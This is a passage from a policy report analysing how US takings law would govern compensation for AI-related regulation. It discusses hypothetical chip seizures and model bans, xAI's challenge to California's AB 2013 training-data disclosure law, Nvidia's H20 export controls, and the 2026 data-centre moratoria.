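An owner who proves a taking receives the property's market value on the day the government took it, plus interest, but nothing for lost business. In 1925, the Supreme Court held that owners whose land the army had taken for a weapons-testing site in Maryland could not recover for the corn-canning business they had run there. On the same principle, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims will let Slide Fire seek the value of its patents but not its lost revenue. The company may also recover what it spent destroying the bump stocks, under a separate doctrine that covers money the government unlawfully makes someone pay.

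This leaves the award far below an owner's loss. ATF estimated that lost future production and sales came to almost twice the value of the existing devices. A takings award would not cover most of that, apart from any part reflected in the value of patents.

Owners who bring takings claims against the federal government normally get money rather than an injunction, because the Constitution allows the government to take property if it pays. The Tucker Act lets owners sue the United States for payment afterwards, so courts see no need to stop a lawful taking in advance. An owner who wants to keep the property has to challenge the rule's legality in another court, as Michael Cargill did. Musser advises lawmakers to include a compensation procedure in any AI law that might take property, because a court is less likely to strike down the law if companies have a way to claim payment.

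Compensation usually comes from a standing Treasury fund rather than the budget of the agency that made the rule. The compensation requirement may therefore restrain a federal agency less than economic theory suggests.

### Three possible AI rules

An order to hand over AI chips would give owners the strongest claim, because it would closely resemble the one in *Horne*. For the two-year-old cluster in the earlier example, the government would owe the market value of $6 billion, plus interest. The government would probably cite *Mugler* and argue that the chips were dangerous. But AI chips have many harmless uses, and the Federal Circuit noted that its main precedents for seizures without compensation relied on legal authority that existed long before the owner possessed the goods. Chips on sale today are not subject to any long-standing ban on possession like the one that defeated the bump-stock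 owners' claim in 2021.

The government would have a better defence in a real emergency, since courts sometimes excuse it from paying for property it takes or destroys to prevent an immediate disaster. It might also order owners to destroy their own chips, but whether it would then have to pay them depends on which court is right about bump stocks.

A ban on selling access to a model would give the developer a much weaker claim. As in *Andrus*, the developer would keep its property and lose one way of earning money from it. It could still use the model for its own research or products, so the loss would not be total even if *Lucas* applies to software. Under *Penn Central*, it would have to show a very large fall in value and a reasonable expectation that the government would not interfere with sales. A company that had publicly called for regulation of such models would have difficulty showing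 that expectation.

The claim would be stronger if the rule banned all use of the model, which would resemble the treatment of Slide Fire's patents. It would be stronger still if the rule required the developer to delete the model, which would resemble the treatment of Slide Fire's bump stocks. Forcing developers to disclose training data raises a separate question about trade secrets, which is at issue in xAI's case against California.

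A licence requirement for large training runs is the hardest of the three to challenge. The Supreme Court held in a 1985 wetlands case that having to apply for permission is not in itself a taking. The owner would normally have to wait for a refusal before claiming compensation, and could still use the chips to run finished models. In the earlier example, losing the right to train reduces the cluster's value by $1.8 billion out of $6 billion, or 30%. Courts have left far larger losses uncompensated.

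The owner could try the argument that failed in *Murr* and treat the capacity to train as a separate property, which would make the loss 100%. The government would prefer to include the building and the power contract. If they were worth another $6 billion and kept their value, the loss would be only 15%. *Murr* concerned land, so its factors do not fit machines exactly, but courts have generally refused to divide property into separate rights and then find that one of them has been taken entirely.

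These differences give the government a reason to choose the cheaper rule. Seizing the cluster would cost taxpayers $6 billion, while refusing a training licence would probably cost them nothing. But refusing a licence may also be less safe, because an owner who keeps the chips could train on them secretly.

### Should the government pay more often?

Doremus argues that courts would decide these cases better if they recognised them as conflicts over legal transitions. In her view, owners usually object to the change from the rule under which they invested, and to what they see as an unfair share of the cost of that change, rather than to the new rule itself. She would require owners to identify a change in legal principles, and then have courts consider whether the change was justified, foreseeable, abrupt and general.

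She favours paying only in limited cases because she thinks laws already change too slowly. People value what they have more than what they might gain. In one experiment, students given a mug asked a median price of $5.25 for it, while those without one offered at most $2.75. Owners therefore tend to fight harder to keep a rule than others do to change it, and a duty to compensate them adds another obstacle to change.

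Her approach would give a mixed result for the bump-stock ban. The justification was strong, since the devices had just helped one man shoot hundreds of people. The change was partly foreseeable, because ATF had approved a similar device in 2002 and then classified it as a machine gun in 2006, but its ten later letters made a ban harder to foresee. The 90-day deadline was abrupt, although ATF had announced a year earlier that it was considering a rule. The ban covered every owner, but its cost was uneven. The GAO's *Department of Justice, Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (2019) records that ATF expected the one remaining manufacturer to go out of business.

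The legal scholar Richard Epstein argues that governments should compensate owners much more often. In *Takings* (1985), he argued that ownership includes the rights to possess, use and sell property, so a government that removes any of these rights has taken something. On this view, the traders in *Andrus* should have had a claim. Epstein allows two main exceptions. The government need not pay when it stops owners from wrongfully harming others, or when the rule brings them benefits that make up for the loss, as a height limit may do for neighbours who all keep their view. If the government did not have to pay in other cases, he argues, a majority could make a few owners pay for things that it would not buy with its own taxes.

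Doremus answers, much as Kaplow does, that owners with a lot to lose can usually defend themselves in politics. This is plausible for large AI companies, but less so for someone who owned a single bump stock. Under Epstein's position, the government would also have to assess millions of claims, which would greatly increase what Michelman called settlement costs.

The two approaches would often agree about a ban on an AI model that had already caused serious harm. Epstein would treat the ban as stopping a wrong, and Doremus would find it well justified. They would be more likely to disagree about a precautionary ban, adopted before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous. Under Epstein's approach, the developer would have a good claim to payment, because the exception for harmful uses would be hard to apply. Doremus would also ask how much warning the developer had received and whether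 the ban applied equally to its competitors.

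## xAI against California: is forced disclosure of training data a taking?

A trade secret is valuable only while competitors do not know it, so a law can destroy its value by making the owner publish it. On 29 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, sued California on that ground to block Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a law on training data that took effect three days later.

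### What California requires and what xAI claims

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians, including free systems, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data online. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics a summary must address. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law exempts systems used solely for security, aircraft operation or national defence, but has no exemption for trade secrets.

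The governor signed the law in September 2024, but it covers models released since 1 January 2022. It sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects California to enforce the law through its general unfair competition law.

xAI posted a short summary the day after it sued, but feared that the state would demand more. According to Goodwin (2026), it asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently forbid the attorney general to enforce it. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company said that its secrets were the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. A rival that learned the sources, it argued, would immediately go and acquire whatever it was missing.

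xAI argued that forced publication ends its right to exclude others, which is equivalent to a seizure, so the state must pay regardless of its reasons. If the court disagreed, xAI said it should still win under *Penn Central*, the three-factor test that courts apply to most regulation. It also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow.

California replied that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). The dispute therefore depends largely on how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be, which the law does not specify.

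### Why the judge refused to suspend the law

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction that would have protected xAI from enforcement while the case continued. He accepted that details about datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI had written mostly about the AI industry and very little about itself. Its complaint conceded that many companies' datasets overlap, and did not allege that xAI's datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

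xAI may be able to fix this defect. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) points out that the judge ruled on the complaint as xAI had written it. The company could describe its secrets more precisely, and courts often let litigants file such details under seal.

A harder problem for xAI is that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries. Sokhansanj argued in January that if California accepts these, xAI will probably have to show that complying would cause it a loss that its rivals did not suffer. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A competitor probably could not copy a model from that.

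xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and companies must still publish their summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a win for xAI would not strike down the law.

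### When a secret counts as property

The Supreme Court first held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they could sell a product, and the agency wanted to use one company's data to evaluate other companies' applications. Monsanto's rights depended on when it had submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978 the pesticide statute guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, and the court held that the government would have to pay if it broke that guarantee. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted before 1972, when there was no guarantee, or after 1978, when companies knew under a new statute how the EPA would use their data.

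According to Musser, only one court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that made them report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them. The First Circuit ruled for the companies, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publication destroys a secret completely, so the state must always pay under the *Lucas* rule for total losses. The other thought that the *Lucas* rule covers only land, but that the law failed the *Penn Central* test anyway.

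If the first judge was right, xAI only has to prove that AB 2013 would expose a real secret, however small. But under *Penn Central*, it must also show a serious loss and a reasonable expectation of secrecy, and the state can argue that the public benefit outweighs both.

The Ninth Circuit has already applied the *Penn Central* test to trade secrets, in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). The case concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain price increases to a state agency. Companies may mark parts of their reports as trade secrets, and the agency may publish those parts only if the public interest requires it. The court rejected a claim that every such publication would be a taking. According to the law blog Inverse Condemnation, the judges declined to apply *Lucas* to trade secrets and thought drug companies could not reasonably expect secrecy in such a heavily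 regulated industry.

The drug companies' trade association asked the Supreme Court in February 2026 to review that reasoning (SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*). xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) supports the request and argues that the ruling conflicts with *Monsanto*. The argument has some force because the Supreme Court protected the data Monsanto had submitted under a promise, even though pesticides were also heavily regulated. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also fits drug companies better than xAI, because few rules applied specifically to AI when xAI started work in 2023.

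### Why AI companies depend on secrecy

Other forms of intellectual property protect AI developers poorly. As Musser explains, copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Patents are available only for inventions that a company can define precisely, but many advances in AI come from better data selection, more computing power and practical know-how. Trade secret law covers all of these, but its protection, unlike that of a patent or copyright, ends once the information becomes public.

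Companies can also easily lose these secrets without being forced to disclose them. A competitor can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, or use carefully chosen questions to test whether the better model was trained on particular data. This risk gives companies a reason to disclose as little as possible, but it also weakens their claims for compensation, because a secret is worth less if rivals would soon have discovered it.

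A trade secret reported to a regulator in confidence remains secret. Drug companies have filed thousands of claimed trade secrets with Oregon since 2018, and the state had published none of them by the time of the 2025 ruling. An agency may still leak the information or, as in *Monsanto*, use it to help a competitor. Unless that happens, the owner keeps its advantage, and a court would have little reason to find a taking. The drawback is that customers, journalists and outside researchers learn nothing directly.

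### Models released before the law

Two commentators at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, consider the law's reach back to 2022 a weak point for California. Sokhansanj writes that it could strengthen the takings claim, because companies developed the information before they knew they would have to disclose it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, adds that it undermines one of the state's best defences, which is that disclosure is a condition of doing business in California and companies can refuse it by staying away. That defence is much weaker for a model released years ago, because the company can no longer decide to stay away.

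The point is sound but helps xAI less than it might seem. xAI began developing models in March and April 2023 and released Grok-1 that November, two months before a legislator introduced the bill. Grok-2 followed in August 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, after the governor signed it. xAI's claim that the law surprised it is therefore strong for Grok-1, debatable for Grok-2 and weak for the later models, except where xAI had collected their data earlier. Secrets about Grok-1 are also probably worth the least by now, unless xAI still uses the same data.

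Hattingh also doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected secrecy even in 2023. California already required companies to disclose the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, and nobody could assume that a new industry would stay unregulated. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for much stronger AI governance. Still, expecting regulation does not necessarily mean expecting to have to publish training data.

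A law limited to models released after its enactment would have removed most of this argument, but the public would have learned nothing from it about systems already in use. A compromise would cover old models only if the developer still offered them after a certain date, so companies could withdraw a model to protect a secret.

### Musser's advice on drafting

To reduce the risk, Musser suggests, among other measures, that lawmakers not promise secrecy for information companies must submit to obtain a benefit, such as a licence to operate a model. This follows directly from *Monsanto*, but it works only for future submissions. A government that cancels an earlier promise of secrecy and publishes what it holds risks a claim. Without a promise, companies may also submit as little as they can, which matters if the regulator relies on them to report problems candidly.

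Some scholars object that this advice would violate the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits a government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. They argue that if a state must pay to take a secret, it cannot avoid paying by demanding the secret in exchange for a licence. The Supreme Court allowed such an exchange in *Monsanto*. But in *Horne* it treated *Monsanto* as a decision about hazardous products, and refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which growers could be made to give up property.

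The objection is therefore strongest where the product is ordinary and the information has little to do with any danger. A state could more easily defend demanding biosecurity data from the developer of a model that can help design viruses than demanding the sources of a writing assistant's training data. AB 2013 makes no such distinction, and California issues no licence in return for the summary. If a summary exposed a real secret, *Horne* would make it harder for the state to argue that xAI had agreed to the exchange by selling in California.

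The compensation procedure that Musser recommends could follow *Monsanto*, in which the Supreme Court approved a system where companies first took disputes over the value of their data to arbitration. The Massachusetts tobacco law was struck down in full because it had no such procedure, and xAI complains that AB 2013 has none either. California could answer that its constitution lets owners sue for compensation when the state takes property, and that the Supreme Court said in 2019 that courts should generally not block a taking if owners can sue for payment afterwards. An express procedure would strengthen that answer.

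Arbitration would be difficult, however. Suppose a secret combination of datasets earns its owner an extra $200 million a year. Publication costs the owner about $400 million if rivals would have needed two years to work it out, but $100 million if they would have needed six months. An arbitrator would have to estimate how quickly competitors would have caught up, which is very hard to predict in this industry. The owner would at least have to say exactly what the secret was, which xAI did not do in court. But the prospect of payment would encourage companies to label more of their information as secret, and a state that feared large awards might require less disclosure.

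Musser also suggests relying less on disclosure and more on performance standards, which set what a company's model must achieve but let the company keep its methods private. These standards can be hard to write. Researchers have shown, for example, that when reoffending rates differ between groups, no algorithm that predicts reoffending can satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once. Performance standards also wouldn't provide all the information that AB 2013 covers, since a model's test scores don't show an illustrator whether the company trained it on copyrighted pictures.

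Performance standards can also cost companies more than disclosure does. A developer that publishes a summary of its training data loses only part of its lead over competitors, but one whose model fails a required test may lose all its sales. Yet the government would probably owe nothing for those lost sales, as with other bans on selling access to a model, so takings law gives the government a reason to prefer performance standards.

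### Rules on safety-test results

xAI's case does not decide whether a state may require companies to publish safety-test results. Judge Bernal ruled only that xAI had not shown what secrets it would lose by summarising its data. Another developer could make a specific claim about a testing method and get a different answer.

Test results are harder to defend as secrets than the methods. In *Monsanto* the Supreme Court explained that a company cannot claim compensation merely because published data reveals a product's harmful effects and customers stop buying it. The company has lost sales because its product is worse than buyers thought, not because it lost a lead over competitors. The same reasoning would apply if a developer had to publish how often its model helped users with weapons. It would apply less well to the test questions or the training technique that reduced the failures, since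 competitors could copy them.

xAI's own arguments make such a rule easier to defend. The company told the court that consumers learn more from tests of a model's performance than from a list of its data, and that it already publishes some results for this reason. It would have trouble claiming later that results of the same kind were valuable secrets. The public interest is also stronger than it is for training data. Musser notes that states have traditionally had more freedom to restrict property to protect public health, and thinks that this might extend to frontier safety testing.

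Lawmakers have so far mostly avoided the conflict. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety testing but lets them remove trade secrets first, and Hattingh notes that New York's RAISE Act also exempts trade secrets. These exemptions make a takings claim unlikely to succeed, but they also let developers decide first what to hide. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a missing passage concerned a trade secret or an embarrassing result, though a regulator with access to the full report could check.

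Compensation would not solve the First Amendment problem, because paying a company does not entitle a state to compel its speech. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win on this point. Sokhansanj warns that if courts accepted xAI's arguments, they would also threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A state could reduce this risk by collecting the results and publishing them itself. In the Oregon drug case, the Ninth Circuit noted that courts have repeatedly treated this as a narrower measure than forcing a company to address the public.

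Safety rules may sometimes need information about training data too. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, argues that removing dangerous material from training data is probably the best protection against the use of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It adds that outsiders cannot confirm the removal without knowing what the data contained. But AB 2013's summaries are too general to confirm it, and a public list detailed enough to do so could expose real secrets. A confidential inspection could show whether the material was removed without taking anything from the developer.

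## Nvidia's H20 chip: a sudden export control without compensation

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Companies had fifteen months to comply with California's AB 2013 after the governor signed it, but Nvidia had no comparable notice. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had billions of dollars of H20 stock and supplier commitments, and the government offered no compensation for them.

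### A chip designed around the limits

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two products and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under the export controls. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025).

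The analyst Richard Windsor estimated that the H20 has about 14% of the computing speed of Nvidia's high-end H100, Mobile World Live reported. But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, and the 2023 limits did not cover memory speed. Memory speed matters a great deal when a finished model answers users, so the chip was weak for training models but good for running them. The April 2025 requirement closed this gap in the limits by covering the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed.

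The government's stated reason was that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. Some critics thought Chinese companies were already breaking the rules on supercomputers. One group, quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, argued that the machine DeepSeek used to train its V3 model was probably in breach of them.

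### What Nvidia lost

Nvidia first forecast a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, supplier commitments and related reserves, but in May it booked $4.5 billion. Colette Kress, the finance chief, told investors the charge was smaller than expected because Nvidia could reuse some materials. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said the company could not sell or repurpose the stock it was writing off (Fortune, 2025).

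He was too pessimistic. In the following quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge (Nvidia, 2025). The gap between the two figures probably reflects Nvidia's profit margin, because the charge recorded the chips' cost, not their sale price. Still, the reversal was only 4% of the charge.

Taxpayers bore part of the loss even though nobody compensated Nvidia. A company can normally deduct written-off inventory from its taxable profit, and Nvidia's accounts imply that the $4.5 billion charge reduced its tax expense by about $800 million. Shareholders bore the other $3.7 billion, in a quarter when the company still earned $18.8 billion. A start-up with no profits would have had to wait for any tax benefit and might have failed before receiving it.

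### Sales allowed again, then blocked by Beijing

The US government reversed its position in July 2025 and agreed to license H20 sales, and by late August a few Chinese customers had approval. The administration also announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds, but Kress said that it had published no regulation to put this into effect, according to Fortune (2025). A revenue share is the opposite of compensation, because the company pays for the chance to recover some of its loss. The revenue share was also legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

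Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under these licences by November 2025, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). A 15% share of that would have been $7.5 million. Chinese officials had questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Game Industry Library (2026) reports that Chinese antitrust regulators also made preliminary findings against Nvidia over the degraded products it sold there to comply with US controls. These findings put Nvidia at risk of penalties in China.

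Late in 2025 President Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The rule that followed (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 15 January and replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, shipments to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export. Chips made in Taiwan therefore enter the country first, where the government charges a 25% tariff on them and so gets a share of the sale without directly taxing the export.

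Beijing then became the main obstacle. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but in July 2026 a US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries came in August, under Chinese import licences that officials also grant case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that by early November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

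On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the $2.4 billion covered the whole Hong Kong stockpile, each chip would have sold for only $4,000, so the figure probably excludes most of the stockpile. It is therefore unclear whether Nvidia or its customers will bear the loss if Beijing keeps refusing entry.

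### Why Nvidia had no claim to compensation

Nvidia kept every H20 and could still sell them in most other countries, so its position was closer to that of the eagle-feather traders in *Andrus* than that of the bump-stock owners.

Nvidia's claim would be even weaker than the traders' because courts have seldom treated permission to trade across borders as property. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), ATF gave a company permits to import semi-automatic rifles and then revoked them. The Federal Circuit refused compensation because the company's expectation of selling the rifles in the United States depended entirely on the permits, so it was not a right that came with owning the rifles.

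Nvidia could argue that the H20 needed no licence before April 2025, so the company lost an ordinary freedom to sell, not a permit that officials could withdraw. It could also cite the 2021 bump-stock case, in which the Federal Circuit said that a broad power to regulate in future does not limit what owners already have. But this argument helps only if access to a foreign market is property. In a 1904 case about imported tea, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to foreign trade that limits Congress's power over it.

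The lost orders would not support a claim either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output, so it could not deliver. The Supreme Court held that the government had appropriated the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. In 1988 the Federal Circuit applied this reasoning to American engineers who lost their jobs in Libya because of US sanctions. Nvidia's Chinese orders and its commitments to suppliers are similar, because the government ended their value without taking them over.

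### Control by letter and control by published rule

Federal agencies normally have to propose a rule, invite comments and wait at least 30 days before applying it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from these steps. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product needs a licence. The requirement can apply as soon as the company receives the letter, and the public may learn of it only when the company tells its investors.

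BIS had used this power on Nvidia before. In August 2022 it restricted the A100 and H100 more than a month before it published a general rule. In October 2023 the government told Nvidia that the new limits on its chips applied immediately, although the published rule allowed 30 days.

Such a letter probably also avoids review by Congress. Agencies must send most new rules to Congress, which can reject them, but they need not send rules aimed at one identified company and its circumstances, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Nvidia's rival AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its own China chip, so the government did not single Nvidia out.

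The government had a good reason to act without notice. If it had delayed the control until the end of July, Nvidia could have sold about $10.5 billion more of the chips to China, judging by the sales it said it had lost or expected to lose. A delay would have spared Nvidia most or all of the loss on its inventory but defeated much of the purpose of the control. The government could have stopped the shipments just as quickly while compensating Nvidia for the inventory, at a cost to taxpayers of up to $4.5 billion.

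The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, gave companies months to prepare. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 for some provisions. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

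Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The change of president probably mattered more, but the delayed compliance date gave the new administration time to abandon the rule before it stranded any goods or investments.

Abandoning the rule by press release left companies uncertain for another 18 months. GAO found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, and BIS did not formally remove most of it until 19 November. Until then, companies had to decide how much to rely on a promise not to enforce it.

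The rule that removed it also includes some transition relief. It restricts data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies remote access to computing power above a threshold of roughly 760 H200s. The rule took effect on the day of publication, three days after BIS released the text. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence, and some shipments already on their way have a 30-day exemption.

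The 90 days may help less than they seem to, because BIS could refuse the licence. Morrison Foerster also describes the rule's statement about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements as contestable. If BIS decides that some of these arrangements were illegal all along, their operators could face penalties for conduct they had thought lawful.

### Does designing to the limit deserve protection?

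By early 2025 investors had good reason to expect further controls. The 2023 rule already covered two chips that Nvidia had adapted for China. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold to let China use it for AI, she would control it the next day.

She did not do so, and Nvidia sold the H20 openly for more than a year, including $4.6 billion worth in the last quarter before the requirement. Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager, told Fortune (2025) that the change had caught Nvidia somewhat by surprise. An investor could reasonably have expected the H20 to stay legal for a while, but not for as long as Nvidia wanted to sell it.

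A numerical limit is useful because companies can plan around it. If they also have to guess how the government might tighten it, they may give up harmless sales that the government would have allowed. BIS could have included memory speed in the 2023 rule but chose not to, and Nvidia did what the rule allowed. The January 2026 rule for the H200 limits memory speed as well as computing speed.

But a limit only approximates the danger it is meant to control, and a chip designer often knows better than the regulator what the limit fails to measure. Compensation would pay companies to find such gaps and build products that depend on them, a problem that bump stocks also raised. This concern is much weaker for a chip that happens to fall below a limit and sells well in many countries, and its maker also loses less if the limit changes.

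Nvidia's profits weaken its case further. Excluding the charge, the company's gross margin was 71%. If its margin on H20s was only 50%, two quarters of H20 sales at the last quarter's level would have earned more than the $4.5 billion charge. Compensating Nvidia for the leftover stock would have removed most of the risk from a product that had probably already made money.

An advance ruling might be a better form of protection. BIS could examine a proposed design and promise not to restrict it for a fixed period, except in an emergency. A company that built the chip relying on that promise would have a much stronger claim, for the reason Logue gives for protecting tax breaks. The promise would have to be binding, since ATF's letters to bump-stock makers did not stop the agency from reversing its position. BIS would also need to test designs for dangers its limits miss, which it failed to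 do with the H20.

### Did Nvidia learn to anticipate?

Kaplow expects companies to plan for the risk of legal change if nobody will compensate them for it. Some of Nvidia's behaviour fits this. After the 2022 controls, it moved some testing and distribution out of China, according to NBC Miami. In February 2026, a month after the H200 rule, Nvidia assumed in its forecast that it would earn nothing from data-centre computing chips in China, and it did so again in August. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the company set up a board committee in November to oversee export controls and trade risk.

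Kaplow's theory predicts only that Nvidia would have built more H20s if it had expected compensation, and nobody can observe how many more. Nvidia designed the H20 after an earlier rule had restricted its China chips, and it built up $4.5 billion of inventory and commitments. This seems to count against the theory, but a company that judges a risk correctly may still decide to take it.

The cautious forecasts are weak evidence too. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $96.2 billion in the summer of 2026, more than double the $44.1 billion of early 2025, so leaving China out cost it little. The forecasts may also have reflected Beijing's resistance more than fear of another American control. A smaller company that depended on Chinese buyers would be a better test.

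The policy was also very hard to predict. In 19 months the US government restricted the H20, licensed it in return for a promised share of revenue, allowed a stronger chip and then restricted remote access to chips abroad. A company could have judged the H20's danger correctly and still not foreseen this sequence, which is the problem Adler describes. If companies cannot tell which products the government will restrict, refusing compensation may make them wary of China in general without steering them away from the most dangerous chips. Refusing compensation also gives them a reason to lobby, as Huang did for months before the H200 decision.

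The executives who make these decisions do not always bear the losses either. After the H20 requirement, the top revenue target in Nvidia's executive pay plan fell automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion, according to The Energy Mag. Revenue beat the original target, so the executives would have received the maximum payout without the adjustment. In a worse year, the lower target would have protected their bonuses while shareholders bore the loss. Leaving the targets unchanged would give managers more reason to anticipate export controls.

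AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Washington restricts those cards as suddenly as it did the H20, Nvidia's loss will depend mainly on how many it has already delivered and whether it can sell the rest elsewhere.

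## The 2026 data-centre moratoria and projects already approved

Nvidia could at least sell some of its H20s in other countries, but a developer can't move a half-built data centre. In 2026 many American towns, counties and states halted projects that were already planned, permitted or under construction. Most used a moratorium, a temporary halt to approvals or construction while officials write permanent rules.

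The moratoria mostly respond to concerns about power, water and land. Chatham County's *Data Center Moratorium*, for example, lists infrastructure, water use, energy demand, noise and pollution. Fear of dangerous AI is the stated reason for a federal moratorium bill, but not for most of the state and local halts. The moratoria are relevant to this report because they reduce the value of investment in computing power, as a safety rule could, and because developers are already asking courts who should bear the loss.

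### How the halts spread

McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* counts more than 100 local governments that enacted bans or restrictions in 2026. It also cites an estimate of $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects. The actual loss is probably smaller, since a delayed project may still go ahead and a blocked one may move. Moving is harder when nearby governments also have moratoria. In August, WFAE (2026) listed seven moratoria around Raleigh and Durham in North Carolina, most of them due to expire between December 2026 and May 2027.

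New York adopted the first statewide halt on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* explains that the order suspends discretionary environmental permits for one year for data centres expected to draw more than 50 megawatts. State legislators had passed a harsher bill with a 20-megawatt threshold. According to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), that bill would also have stopped new data centres from starting operations, so it could have left a finished building idle.

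On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid, and stopped approvals until the audit was complete. The order set no completion date. The grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026).

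Giella reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, approving 27 that restricted or opposed the centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped them.

### An exemption in Maine and a lawsuit in Texas

In April, Maine's legislature passed a bill that would have made it the first state with a moratorium. The bill would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in Jay. She said she would have signed the bill with that exemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). Legislators failed to override the veto.

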